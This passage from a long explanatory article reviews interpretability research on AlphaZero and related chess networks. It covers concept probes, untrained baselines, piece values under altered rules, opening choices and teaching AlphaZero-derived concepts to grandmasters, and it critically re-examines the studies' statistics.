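However, the evidence is thin, with only 12 positions, and there is a more ordinary explanation. A penalty on weights pulls a probe's predictions towards the average, so the probe will tend to underestimate very large advantages. Human players usually resign when they lose a queen for nothing, so in a database of human games, many of the positions in which one side is a queen behind will come from the middle of an exchange. A probe that merely underestimates large advantages could therefore produce the same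 list of outliers. Researchers could separate the two explanations by testing the probe on positions where White is a queen behind and can't win it back. If the errors are just as large there, looking ahead doesn't explain the pattern.

The mate-threat concept gives some independent support for look-ahead. Detecting whether the opponent can give checkmate in one move requires accounting for unplayed moves, and the probes for this concept keep improving in the later layers, where most others have levelled off. McGrath and colleagues take this as evidence that the network encodes at least one step of planning.

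### What the untrained network already contains

The earliest checkpoint, step 0, is the most useful one for separating the effects of the game from those of the network's design. It has the full architecture, including the convolutions, the skip connections that add each block's input to its output, and the 119 input grids, but its parameters are random. Because the network has learned nothing yet, anything a probe finds there comes from the input and the design.

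For many concepts, probe scores are low at every layer at step 0 and remain low thousands of steps later, when the network still plays badly. So the network's design doesn't provide these concepts without training.

Piece counts are exceptions. McGrath and colleagues could read them from the raw input and from every checkpoint, because counting White's knights, for example, only takes a sum over one grid. They could read the difference in material between the two sides only after training, which seems odd because a difference between two counts is also a weighted sum of the input grids. This result may reflect the settings of the probe, or how the concept weighs the pieces, more than the untrained network.

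In a smaller experiment, described in *Reinforcement Learning in an Adaptable Chess Environment for Detecting Human-understandable Concepts*, Hammersborg and Strümke (2022) trained self-play agents on 4×5 and 6×6 versions of chess and probed them for four concepts. In the 6×6 agent, which has residual blocks like AlphaZero's, the probes could detect both material advantage and the availability of checkmate before any training. They attribute this to the network's size and its skip connections, which carry information from the input to later layers.

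Checkmate is the more surprising of the two because it depends on how several pieces interact. But a random network computes thousands of arbitrary combinations of its inputs, and a probe trained on 400,000 positions can find some that happen to be useful. A high score after the network is trained is therefore not enough to show that it learned the concept. Only the increase over the score at step 0 counts as learning, and its size can depend on the network, the board and the amount of data used to train the probe.

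Hammersborg and Strümke worked out the full game tree of 4×5 chess and found that perfect play leads to a draw. Their 4×5 agent drew almost all of its practice games, so they concluded that it had learned to play optimally. Over 100 rounds of training, it came to represent material advantage, then threats to the opponent's queen after about 30 more rounds, and possible checkmates after about 50. Yet it only ever weakly represented whether it was in check, which is one of the first things a human beginner learns. The 6×6 agent did learn to represent check.

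Hammersborg and Strümke suspect that the small board is responsible, because the proportion of legal to illegal moves is different there and the concept may be less useful. If so, the cause would be the game rather than the network. But the 4×5 agent also has half as many filters per layer, fewer layers and no skip connections, and it trained on far fewer games, so any of these could be the reason. The result does show that a network can play a simple game very well with only a weak linear representation of a concept that is written into the rules.

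Step 0 also can't show how far the design steers the network towards the concepts, only that the design doesn't contain them. An architectural prior only takes effect during training, so a convolutional network could contain no trace of king safety at the start and still learn local, pattern-like versions of it much more readily than other versions.

### Looking for concepts without a list

McGrath and colleagues also made a first attempt to find concepts without naming them in advance. They used non-negative matrix factorisation, a method that splits a table of numbers into a small set of recurring patterns. Each of AlphaZero's blocks produces 256 activations for every square of the board. Collect these in a table $Z$ with one row per square and one column per activation. The method then looks for two smaller tables without negative numbers whose product is close to the original:

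$$Z \approx \Omega F, \qquad \Omega \geq 0,\; F \geq 0$$

The rows of $F$ are the patterns, which the group calls factors, and $\Omega$ records how strongly each factor is active on each square. In a toy network with four activations per square and two factors, $A = (1, 0, 2, 0)$ and $B = (0, 1, 0, 1)$, the activations $(3, 1, 6, 1)$ on a square are exactly $3A + B$. Because no entry of $F$ or $\Omega$ is negative, factors can add up but never cancel each other, which tends to produce patterns that people can recognise.

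The group extracted 36 factors from each of the 20 blocks, 720 in all. They could map where each factor is active on the board in a given position, then look for a rule that fits the maps. They found rules for some factors, including one that tracks diagonal moves. Most factors in the later layers remain unexplained.

That fits the probe results, which level off around layer 10. The human concepts on the list seem to describe the first half of the network much better than the second. Kramnik told Doggers that some patterns that matter to AlphaZero make little sense to humans, and he suspected that people might be missing important patterns in chess. One would look for such patterns among the unexplained factors.

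An unexplained factor isn't necessarily an alien concept, though. The group chose to use 36 factors. If a block contains more than 36 distinct features, the method has to merge some of them, and a merger of two ordinary chess ideas may look like nonsense on a map. The commenter who asked about jumps in performance also thought the factorisation too crude to show that AlphaZero works by concepts, which seems fair. If a factor has an obvious meaning, that is good evidence that the network represents something like it, but when no meaning is apparent, the fault could lie with the network, the method or the person looking at the map.

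Later researchers used sparse autoencoders, which can split a layer into far more features, for the same purpose. *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents* (2024) applies them to Leela Chess Zero, the open-source engine built on AlphaZero's method, and examines the network together with its tree search. The aim is to find concepts about plans, which lists of single-position properties tend to leave out.

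### A replication on an open network

DeepMind never released AlphaZero's network, so outsiders could not repeat the analysis on it. McGrath and colleagues write that sharing the code, parameters or activations would be technically infeasible.

Leela Chess Zero offers a way around this. Volunteers generate its self-play games on their own computers, and the project publishes its networks, including checkpoints from the middle of training. Its T30 family of networks has the same architecture as AlphaZero. Hammersborg and Strümke (2023), in *Information based explanation methods for deep learning agents*, probed 12 checkpoints for eight concepts, among them check, threats to either queen, doubled pawns and open files that both players' rooks contest. A ninth set of labels was random. They used the same kind of probe and the same procedure for choosing the penalty as DeepMind.

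The researchers who tested Leela report a "striking similarity" to the AlphaZero results for every concept they tested. The similarity is in the general shape of the plots, because the number of games between Leela's checkpoints varies and they can't be matched one to one with DeepMind's.

This replication makes it much less likely that the findings depend on some detail of DeepMind's private code. But it covers only eight concepts, and none of Stockfish's broad evaluative terms, such as king safety or mobility. It also uses the same rules, training method and architecture, so it can't show which of them is responsible for the concepts.

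### From a probe's score to a shared concept

McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that their probes show which concepts can be decoded from the network, not which ones it uses. Methods for testing causation existed, but they require a causal graph, a diagram of which concepts influence which, and the group did not want to assume one that might misrepresent how the network works. They also showed that a weighted sum of human concepts predicts AlphaZero's evaluations, with material important early in training and king safety and mobility important later. This links the concepts to the network's output, but only by correlation. If the network responded to open lines near the king and had no overall measure of king safety, its evaluations would still rise and fall with Stockfish's king-safety term.

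Later work, *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025), intervenes directly on a Leela network using activation patching. This method runs the network on a position and on a slightly altered version of it, copies some activations from one run into the other, and checks whether the preferred move changes. If it does, the network was using those activations. The method suits this Leela network, a transformer with 15 layers and about 109 million parameters, because the network keeps a separate set of activations for each square. The experiments show that causal tests are feasible in chess. They don't establish that AlphaZero used the concepts on McGrath's list, because they study looking ahead and AlphaZero's network is convolutional.

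Hammersborg and Strümke put a filter that hides as many pieces as possible in front of a chess network, and train the filter and the network together to reproduce the move probabilities of an existing model. The hidden pieces can't have influenced the result, so the method shows which pieces the new network uses. But this network is a copy trained to work with the filter, so it may not use the same pieces as the original. Also, showing that it uses the rook on h1 isn't enough to show that it has a concept of king safety.

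The scores are also easy to misread because people chose the concepts in advance. A high $r^2$ for king safety means that a probe can predict most of the variation in king safety from the activations, but king safety may still account for little of the activations themselves. Each probe extracts one number from a layer of 16,384, and the network could contain hundreds of other quantities unknown to players without changing any score. The probes therefore support the claim that AlphaZero has many human concepts, but they provide almost no evidence about what share of its concepts are human. The group used the factorisation to address this question, and the mostly unexplained factors in the later layers suggest that the share may be modest there.

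The test positions are another human contribution, since they come from human games. Lovering and colleagues, whose study of Hex uses artificial boards, point out that human games are not typical of what AlphaZero encounters in training. This could lower the scores if the network represents unfamiliar positions badly. Using human games could also raise the scores. A castled king in these games usually stands behind a row of pawns with few enemy pieces nearby, so a probe could get a decent king-safety score by reading little more than the king's location. Comparison with the untrained network only partly addresses this problem, because training could also make the king's location easier to read.

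The miniature chess agents partly test whether the probes' success depends on human games. No archive of human games exists for 4×5 or 6×6 boards, so Hammersborg and Strümke took their positions from games between many different checkpoints, with some random moves mixed in. The probes still found material advantage and threats to the queen, in the same broad order as in AlphaZero. Their success therefore does not depend on human games, at least for such simple concepts. This evidence does not show whether the same is true for king safety or space.

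Finally, Stockfish's formulas are only stand-ins for what players mean. Grandmasters don't judge king safety by adding up the numbers in Stockfish's code, and two engines can define the term quite differently. McGrath and colleagues chose the old Stockfish 8 so that they could compare their results with earlier observations about AlphaZero's style. Using these formulas makes low scores ambiguous. When the score for threats drops in AlphaZero's later layers, the network may have stopped representing threats, or it may represent them more accurately than Stockfish's formula does. The second seems more likely, given how strongly AlphaZero played. High scores are less of a problem, since a formula that programmers wrote to measure king safety presumably captures a good part of it.

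Chess is also unusual in having such formulas. A member of the Alignment Forum who shared the work of McGrath and colleagues was encouraged by it, but worried that the method would be hard to extend to fuzzier subjects, where nobody can reliably define the concepts. The definitions are incomplete even for chess. *Concept Discovery and Transfer in AlphaZero* (2023), a follow-up by a team that included some of the same researchers, notes that the probing work ignored AlphaZero's search and sequences of moves, and mostly covered concepts that people already had. A plan that unfolds over ten moves is hard to write as a function of a single position, so these probes would probably miss it.

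## Piece values, openings and changed rules

A network can represent the concept of material and still value it differently from a human player, or it can arrive at the same values in a different way. McGrath and colleagues examined both possibilities by fitting AlphaZero's evaluations to human concepts and comparing its development in training with five centuries of human games. In *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* (2020), another DeepMind team, Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues, retrained the system under nine altered sets of chess rules.

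### What a queen is worth

Beginners learn that a pawn is worth 1, a knight or bishop 3, a rook 5 and a queen 9. To find AlphaZero's values, McGrath and colleagues counted how many more pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens the side to move had than its opponent. They then predicted the value head's output $v$ from these five differences:

$$\hat v = \tanh(w_P d_P + w_N d_N + w_B d_B + w_R d_R + w_Q d_Q + b)$$

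The function tanh maps any number into the range from −1 to 1, where the value head's outputs lie. Dividing each piece's weight by the pawn's weight gives its value in pawns. With invented weights of 0.2 for a pawn and 0.6 for a knight, the knight is worth 0.6/0.2 = 3 pawns. If $b$ is zero, a player with an extra knight but two fewer pawns gets $0.6 - 0.4 = 0.2$, and tanh(0.2) is about 0.2, a small advantage.

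The group fitted the weights on 100,000 positions in which at least one piece count differed between the players. They minimised the absolute error because minimising the squared error systematically gave weights that were too low. Half-finished exchanges are a likely reason. A player who is a queen down but about to recapture has a normal evaluation, and squaring the errors gives such cases a lot of influence.

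After 128,000 training steps, the fitted values were close to the conventional ones. McGrath and colleagues plot them as curves, but Tomašev and colleagues give numbers for an AlphaZero trained on ordinary chess: 3.05 for a knight, 3.33 for a bishop, 5.63 for a rook and 9.5 for a queen. They used almost the same formula, but to predict the results of 10,000 games that AlphaZero played against itself instead of the value head's output. Human systems value rooks between 4.5 and 5.5 and queens between 8.5 and 10, so AlphaZero's rook is the only piece outside the usual range, by a small margin.

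This agreement doesn't depend on a deep network. Beal and Smith (1997) learned piece values with a conventional search and temporal difference learning, which adjusts each evaluation towards the ones that follow it. A program using the learned values played at least as well as one using the values in elementary chess books. Since two very different learners arrived at usable piece values, the game explains those values much better than convolution does. In both cases, though, people had decided in advance that each type of piece should get one number.

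A single fixed value for a piece leaves out how its worth depends on the rest of the board. In *PAWN*, Tang, Davulcu and colleagues (2026) trained networks to predict what individual pieces are worth in grandmaster games, with Stockfish 17 supplying the correct answers. Giving the network information about the whole board reduced the average error by 16 per cent, to about 0.65 pawns. A knight's value of 3 is therefore an average over good and bad knights. AlphaZero can match that average without representing a fixed value for knights, so the fit shows that it weighs material roughly as people do, but not that it represents material the same way.

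### Material first, king safety later

McGrath and colleagues repeated the fit with six of Stockfish's broader terms in place of the piece counts. They divided each term by its standard deviation to make the weights comparable. In the 2021 version of their paper, material begins to matter at about 16,000 training steps, and king safety, threats and mobility at about 32,000.

The 2022 version by McGrath and colleagues adds error bars from three random starts and changes some of these timings. In it, material and space have weights distinguishable from zero at 2,000 steps. King safety, threats and mobility follow after 8,000 steps, and their weights grow substantially only from 32,000. Material comes first in both versions, but space came late in 2021 and joint first in 2022, so its place in the order is not reliable.

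Human beginners also start with material, although teachers and books choose that order for them. AlphaZero had no teacher, and its early games were nearly random. In such games, an extra queen probably makes an accidental checkmate more likely, while a safe king matters little against an opponent who can't attack. Beal reported a similar order in a much simpler program, in a 1998 discussion reproduced on the Chessprogramming wiki's *Temporal Difference Learning* page. The relative order of piece values settled after about 500 self-play games, while values for particular pieces on particular squares could take much longer. This may be as much about statistics as about chess, because a handful of piece values appear in almost every game, while a learner sees each of the hundreds of combinations of piece and square less often.

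Kramnik provided a check that did not use Stockfish's formulas. Before seeing the other results, he studied a sample of 100 games between each pair of successive checkpoints. In his view, the network at 16,000 steps had only a crude idea of material and lost pieces in complicated exchanges, while the network at 32,000 understood material well. He found that from 32,000 to 64,000 steps it improved mainly in king safety, as the earlier network underestimated its opponent's attacks and overestimated its own. At 128,000 steps, AlphaZero was better at judging which attacks would succeed, so it could accept a sacrifice, defend and win with the extra material.

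Kramnik's account matches the regression well, and he could not have copied it from the plots. But he is only one judge, and he described the differences in the vocabulary of human chess, which is itself being tested.

Kramnik also had the impression that AlphaZero learned tactics before positional play. McGrath and colleagues suggest that this is because the network spreads its probabilities over many moves early in training, so the search cannot look far ahead, and positional plans take more moves to work than tactical threats. To test the idea, Kramnik chose ten tactical and ten positional opening lines, and the group ran 1,000 games from each set between checkpoints. The table gives the later checkpoint's results.

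| Match | Openings | Won | Drawn | Lost | Elo advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64,000 steps against 32,000 | Tactical | 82.3% | 13.6% | 4.1% | 365 |
| 64,000 steps against 32,000 | Positional | 76.6% | 22.2% | 1.2% | 343 |
| 128,000 steps against 64,000 | Tactical | 53.7% | 33.8% | 12.5% | 152 |
| 128,000 steps against 64,000 | Positional | 37.8% | 58.4% | 3.8% | 123 |

The later network, trained for 64,000 steps, gained slightly more in the tactical lines, which the group calls circumstantial evidence for Kramnik's view. The evidence is weaker than that, because quiet openings produce more draws, and draws shrink an Elo difference even if one player is much better. Among the decisive games, the later network won about 20 for every loss in the tactical lines and about 64 for every loss in the positional ones. By that measure it improved more in the positional lines, so the experiment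 doesn't settle which skill came first.

### Five centuries of first moves

The group then compared AlphaZero's openings with human history. White has 20 possible first moves, and entropy measures how widely a player's choices spread over them:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

An untrained network gives each of the 20 possible first moves a probability of about 1/20, so the entropy is about $\log_2 20 = 4.32$ bits. After a million training steps, the entropy had fallen to 2.76, 2.81 and 3.02 bits in three runs. Among human players, it rose over time. In recorded games from 1400 to 1800 it was 0.33 bits, about what one gets if 94 per cent of players choose one move and 6 per cent another. By the end of the twentieth century it was 1.87 bits.

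Raising 2 to the power of the entropy gives the equivalent number of equally popular first moves. This number fell from 20 to between 6.8 and 8.1 for AlphaZero and rose from about 1.3 to 3.7 for humans. Most early human games began with 1. e4, which moves the king's pawn two squares. Other first moves, such as 1. d4 with the queen's pawn, became common later.

McGrath and colleagues say the reason for the contrast is unclear. It could reflect a real difference between people and networks, or it could arise because AlphaZero's record includes its games as a beginner, while most recorded human games are by fairly expert players.

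The second explanation accounts for much of it. AlphaZero started from a uniform distribution, which has the highest possible entropy, so its entropy could only fall. The earliest human figure comes from 135 games by people who already knew how to play, and nobody recorded the first attempts of players who moved at random. The final figures aren't comparable either, because AlphaZero's training adds noise to its choice of moves, which keeps some probability on even poor moves. The opposite directions of the two curves are therefore weak evidence of whether humans and AlphaZero acquired different concepts.

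AlphaZero's first-move probabilities stayed nearly uniform for about 25,000 training steps. The network then adopted 1. e4 within about another 10,000 steps. Between 25,000 and 60,000 steps, the combined share of four standard replies to 1. e4 rose from 20 to 80 per cent. These changes came after the network had learned the basic value of material and while it was learning to value mobility. This order makes sense because good openings give the pieces room to move, but the timing doesn't show that one change caused the other. The exact step counts also depend on settings such as how often the self-play program receives an updated copy of the network.

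### What the game leaves undetermined

AlphaZero's choice of reply to the Ruy Lopez depended on the random start of its training. The opening begins 1. e4 e5 2. Nf3 Nc6 3. Bb5, when White's bishop attacks a knight. Black's two main answers are 3...a6, which challenges the bishop with a pawn, and 3...Nf6, the Berlin Defence, which attacks White's central pawn. The table shows the probabilities that four separately trained networks gave to Black's third move after a million training steps.

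| Run | 3...a6 | 3...Nf6 | 3...Bc5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89.2% | 5.5% | 0.7% |
| 2 | 2.0% | 92.8% | 0.8% |
| 3 | 4.6% | 88.9% | 1.3% |
| 4 | 85.8% | 7.7% | 1.3% |

All four networks had the same architecture, rules and training method, but two strongly preferred the Berlin and the other two 3...a6. Many experts now regard the two moves as equally good, and the split between runs supports that view.

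Each network's strong preference between near-equal moves is odd. The search rule could plausibly explain it, but McGrath and colleagues did not test this. If two moves have the same average evaluation, the search divides its visits between them roughly in proportion to the probabilities the network already gives them. The network is then trained to match those visits, so nothing moves it back towards an even split. A small difference in the early evaluations can shift visits towards one move, and over many rounds of training this can grow into a strong preference.

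Human players had such habits too, and for a long time they considered the Berlin slightly inferior. Kramnik recalls that chess engines in the 1990s put White about a pawn ahead in the endgame it leads to. He trusted his own judgement, used the Berlin in his 2000 world championship match against Garry Kasparov, and helped make it fashionable. One of the AlphaZero runs adopted it after about 100,000 steps, but another run of the same program preferred the traditional move, so we can't infer much about differences in understanding from the human delay or AlphaZero's speed. When two moves are equally good, the game doesn't determine which one a player chooses, so a difference in repertoire is poor evidence of a difference in concepts.

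### Chess with altered rules

Tomašev and colleagues changed the rules of chess but kept the network architecture, which tests where piece values come from more directly than retraining from a new random start does. If the game determines the values, they should change most where a rule affects what a piece can do, whereas values fixed by the architecture would stay the same under every set of rules.

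The team made nine small changes to the rules but kept the same board and starting position. For each variant, they trained AlphaZero from scratch for a million steps with the same settings. They had it play 10,000 games against itself at one second per move and fitted piece values to the results. A pawn is worth 1 in every row.

| Rules | Knight | Bishop | Rook | Queen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical chess | 3.05 | 3.33 | 5.63 | 9.50 |
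| No castling | 2.97 | 3.13 | 5.02 | 9.49 |
| No castling in the first ten moves | 3.14 | 3.40 | 5.37 | 9.85 |
| Pawns move only one square at a time | 2.95 | 3.14 | 5.36 | 9.62 |
| Stalemate counts as a win | 2.95 | 3.13 | 4.76 | 8.96 |
| Players may capture their own pieces | 3.10 | 3.22 | 5.34 | 9.42 |
| Pawns may also step backwards | 2.65 | 2.85 | 4.67 | 9.39 |
| Semi-torpedo: pawns may move two squares from their second or third rank | 2.72 | 2.95 | 4.69 | 8.30 |
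| Torpedo: pawns may move two squares from anywhere | 2.25 | 2.46 | 3.58 | 7.12 |
| Pawns may also step sideways | 1.80 | 1.98 | 2.99 | 5.92 |

Piece values change most under the rules that make pawns more mobile. When pawns can move sideways, a knight is worth less than two pawns, and AlphaZero often exchanged pieces at about that rate.

Because piece values are measured in pawns, a stronger pawn makes every other piece look weaker. Comparing the other pieces with each other avoids this problem. A bishop is worth 1.09 knights in classical chess and 1.10 when pawns can move sideways, while a queen goes from 3.1 knights to 3.3. These ratios change little, so most of the change is in the value of the pawn.

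The rook fits this pattern less well. It falls from 1.85 knights in classical chess to 1.66 with sideways pawns, but it also falls to 1.61 when the only change is that stalemate wins. The classical estimate is high by human standards, so it may be off. The table has no error bars, and the team describes only one training run for each set of rules. A difference of a few tenths could easily be noise, but with sideways pawns the rook's value measured in pawns halves, which is too large a change to plausibly be noise.

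Removing castling had little effect on most piece values but a large effect on the openings. In classical chess, AlphaZero's main line against 1. e4 was the Berlin, in which White's next move is normally to castle. Without castling, that line disappeared, and the network considered about 40 times as many continuations over the 20 half-moves after 1. e4. Torpedo rules instead narrowed the choice of first move. The network gave 66 per cent of its probability to 1. d4, compared with 38 per cent in classical chess.

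To compare whole opening repertoires, Tomašev and colleagues used the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It takes sequences of opening moves that are typical under one set of rules and measures how much less likely the network for the other rules makes them. If the two networks give sequence $i$ the probabilities $p_i$ and $q_i$, the divergence is

$$D = \sum_i p_i \ln\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

For typical classical openings, the divergence is 2.59 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) when stalemate counts as a win, 5.24 when players may capture their own pieces, and 24.23 when pawns may step sideways. The size of the shift seems to depend more on how useful the new moves are than on how many the rule allows. Self-captures are often legal but made up only 0.7 per cent of the moves AlphaZero played, whereas sideways pawn moves made up 11.4 per cent.

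The smaller divergences are hard to interpret without a baseline for how much two networks trained on the same rules diverge, which the study does not provide. In the Ruy Lopez position, the probabilities of runs 1 and 2 in the earlier table differ by about 3.2 nats on a single move. Most games never reach that position, so it contributes less to the divergence between whole repertoires, but it shows that random starts alone can produce sizeable differences. The random start may also explain why the Berlin dominates in classical chess, although its disappearance without castling is certainly due to the rules, since White's main reply becomes illegal. A run that preferred 3...a6 might have given a different figure from 40.

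Kramnik also studied games from each variant. He found that without castling, king safety mattered as much as ever but took longer to achieve, because the king has to walk to shelter and players must judge when to start. With torpedo pawns, passed pawns became very important because they are hard to stop. Classical players plan around permanent pawn weaknesses, such as a pawn that no other pawn can defend, but this concept lost its use when pawns could move sideways and repair such weaknesses. These observations cover more than material and fit the idea that the rules determine which concepts are useful, but they rest on one expert's reading of the games.

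The experiment can't measure how much the architecture contributes, because any bias from convolution is present in all ten networks and may cancel out in comparisons between them. Tomašev and colleagues had no independent opponents for the variants, so they assumed that the ten networks were about equally strong. They fitted piece values to game results, which depend on the search as well as the network, and did not probe the activations. Applying the same pawn-weakness probe to the classical and sideways-pawn networks would show whether the network stops representing a concept when the rules make it useless, or still represents it but gives it no weight.

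## AlphaZero concepts taught to grandmasters

McGrath and colleagues' probes would miss any concept that AlphaZero has but no player has thought of. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025; first released as a preprint in 2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for such concepts and tried to teach them to four of the world's best chess players. If grandmasters lack a concept that AlphaZero has, people may not have discovered it yet, or human minds may not be able to hold it easily. These possibilities have very different implications for convergence, and trying to teach the concept is one way to tell which is true.

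### Knowledge held by people, by the machine and by both

Schut and colleagues write $H$ for human knowledge and $M$ for machine knowledge. The overlap, $M \cap H$, contains ideas such as material. $H - M$ is the knowledge only humans have. The team gives no explicit example of it, but mentions that human players exploit an opponent's tiredness or shortage of time, which AlphaZero had no reason to learn. For $M - H$, the knowledge only the machine has, the team's example is move 37 in the second game between DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo and Lee Sedol, a very strong move by AlphaGo that surprised both Lee and the commentators.

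The team's definition of superhuman knowledge covers knowledge that people lack and new ways of reasoning with knowledge they have. It excludes a machine's ability to beat people just by calculating more.

For convergence, $M - H$ needs to be divided further into concepts that an expert lacks but could pick up from a few good examples, and concepts that combine so many quantities that nobody could apply them at the board, however good the teaching. If someone learns a concept, it was learnable, but a failed attempt to teach it is much weaker evidence that it was unlearnable, because a better teacher or more time might have worked.

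### From a search tree to a direction

The team started with positions from AlphaZero's own games. They compared two versions of AlphaZero 75 Elo points apart, a gap at which the stronger side scores about 61 per cent, and kept the positions where the two chose different moves. The knowledge behind such a disagreement probably developed late in training, so it is less likely to be elementary.

From each position, AlphaZero's tree search produces one line of play that it prefers and many that it rejects. If the preferred line follows a plan, some quantity should be higher along it than along the rejected lines. The team looks for this quantity as a direction $\mathbf{v}$, a list of weights like those of a linear probe. Nobody has to label the positions, because the search supplies the comparison. Let $\mathbf{z}_t^+$ be the activations $t$ moves into the chosen line and $\mathbf{z}_t^-$ the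 activations at the same depth of a rejected line. The problem is then

$$\min \lVert \mathbf{v} \rVert_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad \mathbf{v}^\top \mathbf{z}_t^+ \geq \mathbf{v}^\top \mathbf{z}_t^- \;\text{ for all } t \leq T$$

As with the probes, most of the weights end up at zero. The conditions require the weighted sum to be at least as high in the chosen line as in the other line at every depth up to $T$. As printed, the problem has a useless solution, because setting every weight to zero satisfies all the conditions and makes the objective zero. The version actually solved presumably also requires a minimum gap between the two sums.

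Suppose the gap must be at least 1 and the layer has only three activations, with invented values:

| Depth | Chosen line | Rejected line | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, 1, 0) | (1, 0, 1) | (2, 1, −1) |
| 2 | (2, 1, 4) | (1, 0.5, 4) | (1, 0.5, 0) |

The solution with the smallest total weight is $\mathbf{v} = (1, 0, 0)$, which puts the chosen line ahead by 2 at the first depth and by 1 at the second. Weight on the second activation would be less effective, since at depth 2 each unit adds only half as much to the gap as a unit on the first. The candidate concept is therefore whatever the first activation measures.

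Some plans prevent something, such as the loss of a piece, and for these the team reverses the inequality. If the two lines have similar evaluations and visit counts, the choice between them may be arbitrary, so the team discards the pair. The team also compares the chosen line with rejected lines that branch off one or more moves later, which adds conditions and makes $\mathbf{v}$ less likely to blend several ideas.

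Even so, one position gives far fewer conditions than the 16,384 weights in $\mathbf{v}$, so many directions satisfy them. The sparsity requirement narrows these to one, but nothing so far shows that this direction represents a concept rather than an accident of one position.

The team compared positions from AlphaZero's games with positions from grandmaster games to decide which layers to search. They ran both sets through AlphaZero's network and counted the independent directions in which the activations varied. At layer 19, the end of the main stack, the count was 8,269 for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for human games. At layer 23, in the policy head, the counts were 6,771 and 6,544. The counts for the raw inputs were almost the same (728 and 730), so a greater variety of boards doesn't explain the gap.

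Schut and colleagues take these counts as evidence that $M - H$ isn't empty. However, the network trained on positions like those in AlphaZero's games, so it may just represent familiar kinds of positions in more detail. An extra direction also needn't correspond to anything useful to a player. The counts are a reasonable guide to where to look for superhuman knowledge, but weak evidence of it.

### Filtering for concepts that a network can learn

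The team defines a concept as a unit of knowledge that helps with some task and leaves out irrelevant information. They test whether a candidate concept helps by teaching it to another network. For each $\mathbf{v}$, they collect "prototypes", other positions whose chosen and rejected lines satisfy the same inequalities. The student is an earlier checkpoint of AlphaZero that can play chess but hasn't learned the concept. They use the latest checkpoint whose top move matches the teacher's on fewer than 20 per cent of the prototypes.

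The student then trains on some of the prototypes to reduce

$$\sum_{x} \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_t(x), \pi_s(x)\big)$$

Here $\pi_t(x)$ and $\pi_s(x)$ are the move probabilities of teacher and student in position $x$, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them. The team tested how often the student picked the teacher's most probable move in prototypes that weren't in its training data. For comparison, they trained the same student on random positions from AlphaZero's games.

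Students improved much more when trained on prototypes than on random positions. Fifty passes through a small set of prototypes raised their performance on the concept as much as 10,000 to 250,000 steps of self-play would have. But training on prototypes also improved their play in random positions more than training on random positions did, so some of the improvement seems to come from learning chess more generally rather than from learning one particular concept.

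This filter removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates. The team expected many candidates to be known concepts or to apply to only one position, so the figure doesn't show that nearly all of the knowledge unique to AlphaZero is unteachable. The student is also an earlier version of AlphaZero with the same architecture, so it may learn some things from examples that a person can't, and fail to learn others that a person would grasp from one sentence of explanation.

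### Filtering for novelty

Judging by eye whether a chess idea is new is subjective, since almost any description in words will resemble something familiar. The team therefore used a numerical test. They computed the main directions of variation in AlphaZero's activations for human games, $\mathbf{u}_i^h$, and for AlphaZero's games, $\mathbf{u}_i^a$. They then tried to rebuild each $\mathbf{v}$ from $k$ directions of either kind. The novelty score is the difference between the errors:

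$$\min_{\beta} \Big\lVert \mathbf{v} - \sum_{i=1}^{k} \beta_i \mathbf{u}_i^h \Big\rVert^2 - \min_{\gamma} \Big\lVert \mathbf{v} - \sum_{i=1}^{k} \gamma_i \mathbf{u}_i^a \Big\rVert^2$$

In a made-up case with three activations, let $\mathbf{v} = (0.6, 0.8, 0)$. If human games vary only in the first and third activations, the closest approximation to $\mathbf{v}$ from those games is $(0.6, 0, 0)$, which leaves an error of $0.8^2 = 0.64$. If AlphaZero's games vary in the first and second, $\mathbf{v}$ can be reconstructed from them exactly, so the score is $0.64 - 0 = 0.64$. The team kept a concept only if its score was positive for every $k$ they tried. This removed 27.1 per cent of the concepts that had passed the first filter, leaving under 2 per cent of the original candidates.

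The score doesn't measure what players know, though. Both sets of directions come from AlphaZero's network, so the "human" set describes what AlphaZero computes for positions from human games. A grandmaster may know an idea well but rarely reach positions that call for it, and the filter could then pass it as new. In an ordinary position from a human game, AlphaZero may compute something no human has thought of, and the filter could reject it as familiar. The score may also favor AlphaZero's directions, because the candidates came from its own games.

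### Four grandmasters and their scores

According to *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, a post on the chess site Lichess, the four participants were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Schut and colleagues keep the individual scores anonymous. Kramnik had studied AlphaZero's games in earlier DeepMind projects, so at least one participant already knew its style.

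In the first phase, each grandmaster chose moves in 12 or 16 positions, four for each of three or four concepts. In the second, the grandmasters studied AlphaZero's continuations for the same positions. In the third, they chose moves in new positions that exemplified the same concepts. The team assigned positions to the first or third phase at random and never told the players which concept a position belonged to. Each player received a different set of concepts, drawn from 13 in all. The team reports a total of 36 to 48 puzzles per player, which evidently counts the first-phase positions again in the second phase.

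| Grandmaster | Before teaching | After teaching | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |

The published table lists a gain of 6 points for the fourth player, but the gain calculated from the counts is 9. Together, the players improved from 13 of 52 to 24 of 51, or from 25 to 47 per cent. Scores rose for eight concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two.

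The team reports an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12, and calls it statistically significant. The standard error looks too small. Scores rose for eight concepts, tied for three and fell for two, for a net gain of 11 puzzles, which implies a standard error of at least about 0.3. With a standard error of 0.3, the average gain would still be more than two and a half standard errors above zero, but that calculation treats the 13 concepts as independent when they come from only four people. A cruder check counts only the direction of the ten changes. If each were equally likely to be a rise or a fall, there would be eight or more rises about 5 per cent of the time.

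Grandmaster 1 also accounts for nearly half of the improvement. Without that player, the group still improves, but only from 13 of 40 to 19 of 39.

### A bishop takes two moves to reach e3

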